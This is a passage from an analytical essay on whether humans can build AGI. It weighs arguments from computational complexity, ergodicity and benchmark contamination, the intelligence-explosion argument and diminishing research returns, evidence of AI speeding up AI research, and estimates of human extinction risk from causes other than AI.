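Researchers believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis largely because many clever people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed. They believe NP ⊄ BPP partly for the same reason. NP ⊄ BPP is a weaker assumption and therefore safer, but what happened in October showed that such evidence can mislead.

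In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues that people who think the mind is physical should be especially careful here. A physical process on Earth produced creatures that use language. If no physical process can feasibly do that unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He would sooner doubt P ≠ NP than believe that something so unlikely happened.

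The observation selection effect weakens this dilemma, as it does other arguments from evolution. Evolution also didn't learn from samples of human behaviour, so it never solved Dr. Ingenia's problem. But the dilemma is still a problem for anyone who says that no physical process can feasibly produce human-level intelligence.

Guerzhoy also examined other well-known arguments that language models have built-in limits, and found that even those he could state precisely were far from proven. Fodor, for instance, argued that thinking requires people to work out which of their beliefs a new event affects. Solving that problem exactly is intractable in general, but nobody claims that people always solve it exactly. LeCun argues that AI needs an internal model of the world, and that language models lack one. A large enough neural network could represent such a model, so the question is whether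 training can find it. Guerzhoy concludes that a surprising number of these arguments depend on what machines can learn from a feasible amount of data.

### Averages that mislead

Landgrebe and Smith also think the obstacle is learning, but their argument comes from the study of complex systems. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, and in their October 2026 defence of it, they distinguish complex systems from "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings and behaves differently in different contexts. They argue that people can only partially model complex systems, that a human being is a complex system, and that no program can therefore reproduce human intelligence.

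The technical core of their case is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one example of it for long enough gives the same average as looking at many examples at once. One person who rolls a die 6,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who roll a die once each. For a quantity X that changes over time, the condition is

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left-hand side is the average of X over one very long history, and E[X] is its average over all possible histories.

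Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the failure of this condition with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average multiplier is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a single player who keeps going will get about as many good tosses as bad ones. One of each multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which works out at √0.9 ≈ 0.949 a round, a loss of about 5%.

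Suppose everyone starts with $100. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,000, while a player with 50 good tosses and 50 bad ones has 52 cents. About 86% of players end up with less than $100, and a few enormous winners pull up the average.

Machine learning relies on averages too. Training reduces a model's average error on past examples, and the theory guarantees good results on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as those examples. A model that had learned shoppers' habits from card payments in 2019 would have made poor predictions during the lockdowns of 2020. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life is always changing in this way, so no sample of past behaviour is ever adequate.

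The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic are enough to predict both its average and its typical result. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that it is much simpler than a real complex system. But non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a process hard to model, so they need a further reason to think that intelligence is out of reach.

Losing a guarantee of success also doesn't make failure certain. Shopkeepers had no guarantee in 2020 either, and many of them adapted. Landgrebe and Smith respond that people can deal with new situations without any preparation, and that this ability is what intelligence is. But they are strict materialists, so they accept that at least one kind of physical system has this ability, and nobody had to give that system an adequate mathematical model of the world first.

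### Impossible, or impossible to obtain?

Landgrebe and Smith write that AGI is impossible, but they argue for a narrower claim. When they discuss the principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, they claim that nobody can obtain the equations and starting conditions needed to simulate a brain. A brain has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and no instrument could record what all of them are doing. They don't claim that a brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had this information.

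Their case is therefore an argument that AGI is beyond human reach, and it gives no reason to lower P(possible). In their book they compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but such a machine would break a law of physics, and they don't identify any law that AGI would break.

They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce a single history and would not predict an open environment. But an accountant's life is also a single history, and she can't predict her environment very far ahead, yet an exact simulation of her could still do her job.

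Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes two meanings of "cannot". An "epistemic cannot" means that no currently known method can model complex systems, while a "logical cannot" means that no such method could ever exist. He finds that Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical version but support it with evidence for the epistemic one. They write in their book, for example, that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model".

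Landgrebe and Smith mention one example of mathematical impossibility, which is that no Turing machine can always tell which programs will stop. The proof assumes that such a machine exists and derives a contradiction. As Rapaport notes, Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof that artificial general intelligence cannot be built.

Landgrebe and Smith expect mathematicians to discover new types of model, but they say that modelling complex systems would take a bigger revolution than the invention of calculus. They add that leading physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg ruled this out. Rapaport replies that this is an appeal to authority, and that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it. He also quotes a textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite, which rejects the idea that such systems are incomprehensible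 and describes them as algorithmic.

Rapaport also objects that AGI doesn't need such good models. Landgrebe and Smith assume that it requires emulating in detail how the human brain works. But a machine only has to perform within the human range, and it may do so by different means. Landgrebe and Smith also demand that self-driving cars have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be a success.

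All thinking uses simplified models, because anyone who tried to take account of everything would never act. Landgrebe and Smith argue that approximate models of complex systems fail when their errors grow exponentially. Such growth does ruin long-range forecasts, but it is much less of a problem for someone who checks the situation every second. A driver, for example, can watch the road and keep correcting her course even though she can't predict the traffic an hour ahead.

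Rapaport observes, too, that Landgrebe and Smith class steam engines and computers as complex systems that mathematics can't fully analyse. People build both.

One of the book's claims already looks wrong. It says that nobody could even begin to collect the enormous amounts of data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT the year the book came out. ChatGPT's successors still make mistakes, but developers evidently could begin to collect the data.

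### Have the machines seen the answers?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that AI systems score well on benchmarks largely because their training data contain many of the questions and answers, a problem researchers call contamination. A system can then score well without understanding the subject, like a student who has already seen the exam paper.

They have some good evidence. Leading models were scoring nearly 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from public software projects. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. In another study, researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess the missing option, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions before.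 A review of 55 studies found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination.

But flaws in a benchmark can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI audited 138 problems on SWE-bench Verified that a strong model couldn't solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the tests rejected solutions that worked.

A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, compared with over 70% for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the newer problems are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap, and these figures don't show how much.

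They also concede that discrediting a benchmark doesn't show that the ability it was meant to measure is missing.

Contamination can't explain a correct answer that nobody had written down. In a paper dated October 9, 2026, Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines would be unable to cope with sequences of symbols absent from their training material. A week later, the Claude model found its algorithm for 3-SAT. No refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was known before then, so the training data could not have contained a known one. AI systems have also solved other open problems in mathematics, so this was not a single lucky guess.

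Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is a logic system with strict rules, and that their argument concerns open-ended situations. That reply would fit their theory but give up the broader claim that machines only repeat what they have seen. They propose tests that use constantly renewed data from changing conditions, and they expect machines to fail them. The proposal is useful because it turns their thesis into a prediction that could prove wrong.

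Software engineering provides some evidence, since programmers work with changing requirements and other people's code. Landgrebe and Smith blame AI-written code for high maintenance costs and for outages such as Amazon's in March 2026. In a footnote, though, they call language models very effective for this work if people carefully review the output. A machine that always needs careful review is not AGI, but the amount it needs can fall as the machine improves, and their mathematics sets no minimum.

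## Could machines supply the ingenuity that people lack?

If designing an AGI is too hard for human minds, people might still manage to build a lesser machine that finds the design for them, just as people who can't lift a car overhead can build a crane that does. Even cognitive closure would then be less of a worry, since a machine need not share the mental limits of the people who trained it.

### Where the chain starts

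In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and he called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

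His chain starts with a machine much cleverer than people, so his argument doesn't help if people can't build even one as clever as themselves. Chalmers pointed out that the chain could start with a system far less intelligent than us overall, if it could improve itself or design a better successor, and if the successor could do the same. People would then only have to build the first system. The ability that grows could be narrower than general intelligence, such as skill at programming, as long as better programmers can create still better ones and other abilities improve along with it.

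Human beings are the clearest example of something that might start such a chain, and Chalmers didn't think it obvious that anything less intelligent could. One theoretical candidate was computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Nobody had built one when Chalmers wrote, and he saw large practical obstacles to using it as a route to AI.

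The chain also works only if each improvement helps enough with the next. Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and he gives an example of how this might fail. Suppose a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if these gains went on forever, they would total about 21%. If we could measure intelligence on such a scale, a chain that started at 90% of the human level would pass that level, but one that started at 50% would never get beyond 61%.

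### Fishing in a deep pond

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that returns like these are normal. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch because they live near the surface and bite at anything, but the rest are deeper and warier. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s.

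Thorstad also uses a 2020 estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity in the computer chip industry fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip has historically doubled about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law, but companies kept up that pace only by putting vastly more people and money into the work.

He expects machines that do research to have the same trouble, because it comes from the problem rather than the researcher. An AI system might make discoveries faster, but the easy ones would still run out.

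Chalmers argued that small differences between designers can make a huge difference to what they design. His example is Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, and that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Both replies are fair and leave Chalmers's assumption with little support.

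### Difficulty against labour

A simple equation shows what is at stake:

growth rate of A = c × L / Aᵝ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same team achieves the same percentage growth every year. If β is 1, each doubling of A takes twice as much work as the one before.

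With β = 1 and a fixed human workforce, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the next three take four, eight and sixteen years, and the first ten take about two thousand years in total.

Now suppose AI systems do the research, and the labour they supply doubles whenever A does. Each doubling still takes twice as much work as the last, but there is twice as much labour to do it. If the first doubling takes two years, every later one does too, and ten doublings take twenty years.

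Other values of β give different results, and the figures for chips suggest one such value. Moore's law implies 21 or 22 doublings between 1971 and 2014. If those doublings together made the work eighteen times as hard, each doubling made it about 14% harder.

| How much harder each doubling is than the last | Years per doubling, fixed human workforce | Years per doubling, AI labour growing with A |
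|---|---|---|
| 1.14 times (as for chips) | 2, 2.28, 2.60, 2.96 | 2, 1.14, 0.65, 0.37 |
| 2 times | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| 3 times | 2, 6, 18, 54 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 |

So an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity is less discouraging than it sounds. If transistors could have done the research on transistors, with research effort growing in proportion to their number, progress would have sped up. In the last row of the table, progress slows even though AI labour grows.

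Nobody knows which row applies to AI, and the equation includes labour as the only input to research. Thorstad stresses bottlenecks, steps that limit the speed of the whole project. Suppose a project takes nine months of programming and one month of waiting for an experiment to run. Even if AI did the programming instantly, the project would still take a month, so faster programming could speed it up at most tenfold.

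AI labour might also grow more slowly than the technology behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

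These are good reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow without limit. Rapid growth often levels off, and Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model that extrapolated the trend in world population and predicted that the population would be infinite by 2026. But he is arguing against the idea of machines that are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and he accepts that diminishing returns may not greatly threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

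If AGI were three doublings away, reaching it would take 26 years with human labour and nine and a half with AI labour, even under the assumptions in the bottom row. In the equation, a fixed workforce makes progress ever more slowly but never stops. So if the only obstacle were that ideas get harder to find, AGI would be delayed but not out of reach, though a long delay would leave more time for a catastrophe to happen first.

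### Problems that somebody has posed

In October 2026 OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the work. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room one needs to turn a needle, which human mathematicians had settled in three dimensions only the year before.

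In May another OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

People failed to settle the first conjecture in 35 years and the second in 80, even with all the notebooks, colleagues and computers they could get. Machines that people had built then settled both. So when generations of clever people fail to solve a problem, people may still be able to build something that will solve it. Mathematicians had never found the argument that settled Erdős's problem, but they could follow it once they had it, so the problem didn't depend on a concept that human minds can't form.

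Both results measure the ability to answer a question that somebody has already stated exactly and whose answer can be reliably checked. Most work isn't like that. To test messier work, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) created the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent succeeds if its result is judged at least as good as a human professional's.

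The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That is a large improvement in thirteen months, although Fable still fell short on nearly six projects in ten. The index measures whether an agent can deliver what a client wants, so, as in mathematics, somebody else has already decided what needs doing.

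### Are machines speeding up AI research?

Google DeepMind has given different accounts of how much AI speeds up its progress. In October 2026, it reported no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

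Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI to keep a steady pace. The newest models may also have improved faster than those in the October figures. Still, a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic and found a clearer effect. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on an index of benchmark scores. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind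 that number from the public report.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Such polls are poor evidence, and people may well overestimate how much a new tool helps them. But if bottlenecks matter, they would also produce a large gain for each person and a much smaller one for the company.

### Seven times faster at what?

Cotra, whose evolution anchor estimated the computation needed to replay natural selection, now works at METR. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined figures OpenAI had published about its own models and found that the models' pretraining loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years.

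In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Researchers then test it on text that they kept out of its training. Its loss is the average of −ln p over that text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word, or part of a word, that came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

OpenAI uses code from its own software as the test. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a typical p of 37%, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, or a typical p of 40%. The company had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year before one with a loss of about 0.76, or a typical p of 47%, produced the first groundbreaking results. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

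This doesn't mean the models' abilities are growing seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards good answers. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index.

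The ratio is so large partly because the earlier decline was so slow. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observes that loss changed little in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when most of OpenAI's progress came from later training. He mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

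OpenAI credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. If that is right, the falling loss is mostly evidence that human researchers had not run out of ways to improve pretraining, even though progress had looked slow for years.

### Who has the ideas?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers handed over. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 35% of assignments to launch one.

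An agent that watches a training run overnight saves a person from having to do it, but it doesn't supply the idea that the run is testing. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea, and AI helped to carry them out.

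Two months later, some of the researchers had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, the company's programming assistant. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

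Several people at one company complained that AI agents lack "research taste", the sense of which experiments are worth doing. One had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer. These are recollections from a single company, and it is hard to divide the credit for an idea that came up in conversation. They do suggest that AI has begun to contribute ideas, though mostly by improving other people's.

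The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a more controlled test that METR ran in July, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over about two years, volunteers had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction cost about $2,500 of human work, much of it spent on ideas that failed.

Six AI models then tried to improve on a recent record, each with a budget of up to $10,000. The two best achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while METR's checks found that two others had made no improvement. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original.

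Stronger models have come out since, but this was a timed contest in which any improvement shows up within minutes. METR (2026) warns that agents might do well on toy problems like those in many tests and still fail to improve the highly optimised algorithms at the leading laboratories. Inventing a new approach to AI is harder still. The inventor may have to decide that everyone is asking the wrong question. An approach that will eventually win can also do worse than the old one at first, and no program can check whether a half-finished idea deserves another five years of work.

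The record therefore undermines the general claim that people can't build machines that find what people can't. It leaves open the narrower possibility that AGI needs an approach that neither people nor their present machines can invent. OpenAI argues that the burst of results in mathematics could be repeated in pretraining research, where people have often missed simple insights for years. That is plausible, but the evidence so far comes mostly from problems whose solutions can be checked quickly and reliably.

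### The case for a plateau

If AGI does need such an approach, progress could stop before anyone builds AGI. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call a lasting halt of this kind a "technical plateau". They describe it as one way humanity might survive AI, because scientific barriers would prevent anyone from ever making AI systems powerful enough to destroy humanity.

One argument for a plateau is that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so "superintelligence" may not make sense. That wouldn't prevent AGI, which only has to match people task by task. Two other arguments apply directly to AGI. One is that language models will never learn to plan, however large they get, so researchers need a fundamentally different design. The other is that human text will run out, and models will learn badly from text written by other models.

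*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives some support to the worry about data. Patel and Han trained small models using the published methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it only 3.7 times as efficient. If the same is true of the largest models, the field has depended less on new designs than people tend to think, and it could slow down if good data became scarce. But much of the gain came from choosing and filtering data more cleverly, which also takes ingenuity.

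Progress may also be narrower than it looks. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of its four measures of capability, which is based on a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have focused on working under such restrictions. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, and that AI does much worse on the real work inside OpenAI and Google than popular extrapolations imply. This is a strong objection to the extrapolations but a weaker argument for a plateau, because OpenAI's figures for real work are rising too.

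Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne offer three replies to the plateau story: AI systems may improve one another, millions of merely human-level systems would be dangerous enough without superintelligence, and progress so far suggests that AGI is on its way. The first two won't persuade someone who doubts that people can build human-level AI, because both assume it already exists. That leaves only the third, unless Chalmers is right that AI systems can start improving one another before they reach the human level.

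METR found no sign of a major obstacle to Anthropic's progress over the next twelve months, but had no confidence in that conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026). Even a sudden halt next year would not show that AGI is beyond human ability. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider the next few thousand years, and note that doubts about planning and data may matter more for the coming decades. A shortage of text might delay researchers for twenty years, but an obstacle would have to stop every later generation too to keep AGI permanently out of reach.

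## How likely is human extinction from causes other than general AI?

If AGI takes centuries to build, humanity has to survive that long. Human extinction means the death of every human being. AGI might cause it, but only after being built, so the dangers that matter here are natural disasters and disasters people could cause without AGI.

### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have already survived to estimate an upper limit on the rate of extinction from natural causes. Humans have never gone extinct, so nobody can calculate the rate by counting past cases, and adding up known dangers, such as asteroids and volcanoes, would miss any that scientists haven't discovered. Fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so our species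 has survived every natural danger, known or unknown, for roughly 200,000 years.

Let p be the chance that natural causes wipe out humanity in any one year, and suppose it stays the same. The chance of surviving 200,000 years in a row is then (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. To find a ceiling for p, we can ask how high it would have to be to make our survival a one-in-a-million fluke:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻⁶

Taking logarithms gives 200,000 × ln(1 − p) = −13.8. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 13.8 / 200,000, or roughly 1 in 14,000. For people to have had a 10% chance of surviving this long, the right-hand side would be ln(0.1) = −2.3, and p would be about 1 in 87,000.

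If the yearly risk were 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had a 10% chance of lasting this long. That doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the true risk is lower, because our confidence should also depend on what we thought before looking at the fossils. Still, a yearly risk above 1 in 14,000 is very hard to believe. Over a century, a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 comes to about 0.7%, and 1 in 87,000 comes to about 0.1%. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the second figure to about 0.01%.

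An observation selection effect could undermine this argument. Humans had to survive long enough to develop science before they could date fossils, so perhaps species like ours usually die out quickly and we are a lucky exception.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models. In the simplest, a species develops the science to study its past at a random time. If that takes a million years on average, while extinction usually comes within about a thousand, nearly all such species die out first. The few that do develop science typically take only about a thousand years, because those that needed longer are already extinct, so they would look back on a shorter history than ours. In this model, the selection effect can raise the 1-in-14,000 ceiling by only about a fifth, and the other ceiling by less than a factor of two.

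The argument fails if a species can't develop science early. If science always took exactly 200,000 years to develop, every species that developed it would have survived that long, however dangerous its world was. But if the risk of extinction were about 1 in 10,000 each year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about 1 in 500 million, and it seems overconfident to think that developing science early is even less likely than that. The timing of human development has varied a lot. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

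Evidence from other species is also consistent with these upper limits. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and even by the higher estimates, a typical mammal species has about a two-in-a-million chance of going extinct each year. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen every 17,000 years, but people in South Africa thrived before and after an enormous one 74,000 years ago.

None of this covers dangers that are new or growing, such as nuclear war or the spread of disease by air travel. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even. If he was right, and one such war in a thousand would kill everyone, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the higher ceiling on natural risk.

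### Killing everyone, not just nearly everyone

A disaster that killed 99.9% of the people alive today would leave about eight million, roughly the population of New York City. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone in every environment where people live and left any survivors unable to support themselves or have children.

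The blasts and fallout of a nuclear war would kill people mainly in and around the targets. Everyone else might die in a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and harvests fail around the world. Estimates of how bad this would be rely on computer models that nobody has been able to test. Some forecasters consulted by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would.

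The weakest step in the argument that nuclear war would cause extinction is the one from worldwide famine to the death of the last survivors. A war between great powers would probably hit the Northern Hemisphere hardest, and remote Pacific islands are unlikely targets. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord wrote that there was no known scientific pathway from existing arsenals to extinction. But he thought nuclear risk had risen since he finished *The Precipice*, because of the war in Ukraine and a likely new arms race.

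Infected people can carry a disease to places that nobody would bother to bomb. To kill everyone, though, an engineered pathogen would have to spread easily, kill nearly everybody it infected and reach isolated communities before they could protect themselves. If one person in a thousand were naturally resistant, millions would survive. In the discussions Williams describes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, forecasters disagreed about how hard it would be to make a pathogen both deadly and contagious enough, and many doubted that governments would want a weapon they couldn't aim.

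Ord worries that biotechnology is making it possible for more and more people to try to cause a catastrophe, even if very few of them want to. The response to Covid gives some hope, because scientists had several vaccines ready within a year, when experts had expected to wait at least two. But governments spent disappointingly little afterwards on preparing for a worse pandemic.

Climate change could kill everyone directly if the planet became too hot for human bodies. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a ballpark figure of 1% for 20°C of warming, which would make the Earth largely uninhabitable. Reaching that temperature is the least likely step. Ord notes that the UN's climate panel is now 95% confident that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would cause less than 5°C of warming. Even at 5°C per doubling, 20°C would take four doublings, or sixteen times the pre-industrial amount, and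 the air now contains about one and a half times the pre-industrial amount. This is a rough guide, because a hotter planet might respond more strongly to each doubling. But climate change seems much more likely to contribute to extinction through famine and war than to cause it by heat alone.

### Putting a number on it

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. Existential catastrophes include extinction and anything else that permanently destroys humanity's potential, such as a collapse without recovery or a dictatorship that never ends.

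*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists Ord's figures. He put the risk at 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, 1 in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers, and 1 in 50 for a mixed group that includes nanotechnology and lasting dystopias. He put the risk from AI with goals that conflict with ours at 1 in 10.

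If the risks are independent, Ord's figures for everything except AI combine to about 9%. More than half of that comes from the unforeseen dangers and the mixed group, and billions of people could be alive in a dystopia, so 9% would far overstate how likely he thinks extinction is. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, and even that range seems too narrow for dangers nobody has thought of.

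The most systematic attempt to estimate the risk of extinction itself is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events a year or two ahead. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. Forecasts about 2100 couldn't be checked for decades, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts and gave prizes for good arguments.

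Participants estimated the chance that fewer than 5,000 people would be left alive. For pathogens, the organisers asked this only in separate surveys, without discussion, because they feared spreading dangerous ideas. Hadshar compares the superforecasters' medians with Ord's figures, and Williams gives the medians for experts on biological risks.

| Cause | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
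|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.0043% | – | 0.01% |
| Climate change | – | – | 0.1% |
| Any cause, including AI | 1% | 6% | 16.7% |

Both groups rated AI the largest single danger, at 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. Subtracting it from the totals leaves about 0.6% and 3%. But medians for separate causes don't necessarily add up to the median for the total, and the superforecasters' figures for the other causes in the table add up to less than 0.1%. These estimates suggest that informed people put the chance of extinction this century from causes other than AI between 0.1% and 3%.

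The two groups disagreed much more about extinction than about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, which the tournament also covered. The superforecasters put the chance of such a catastrophe from nuclear war at 4%, and the experts put it at 8%. Dividing each group's probability of extinction from nuclear war by its probability of catastrophe suggests that the superforecasters expected about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 to kill everyone, and the experts about one in 15.

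For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.8% and the experts put it at 3%. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe again gives one in 80 for the superforecasters and one in three for the experts. This method is crude, and only seven experts on biological risks answered the final survey. But one in three looks too high, because a pathogen would have to reach nearly every isolated community on Earth. The experts may have had good reasons that they weren't asked to write down.

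*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after months of argument, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader pointed out that about 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which is strongly interested in preventing extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another noted that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of percentages. The answer format probably sways practised forecasters less, but nobody tested how much less.

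The results so far don't settle whom to believe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers, and the two groups were about equally accurate on them. People who did well on those questions didn't tend to give higher or lower estimates of extinction risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July.

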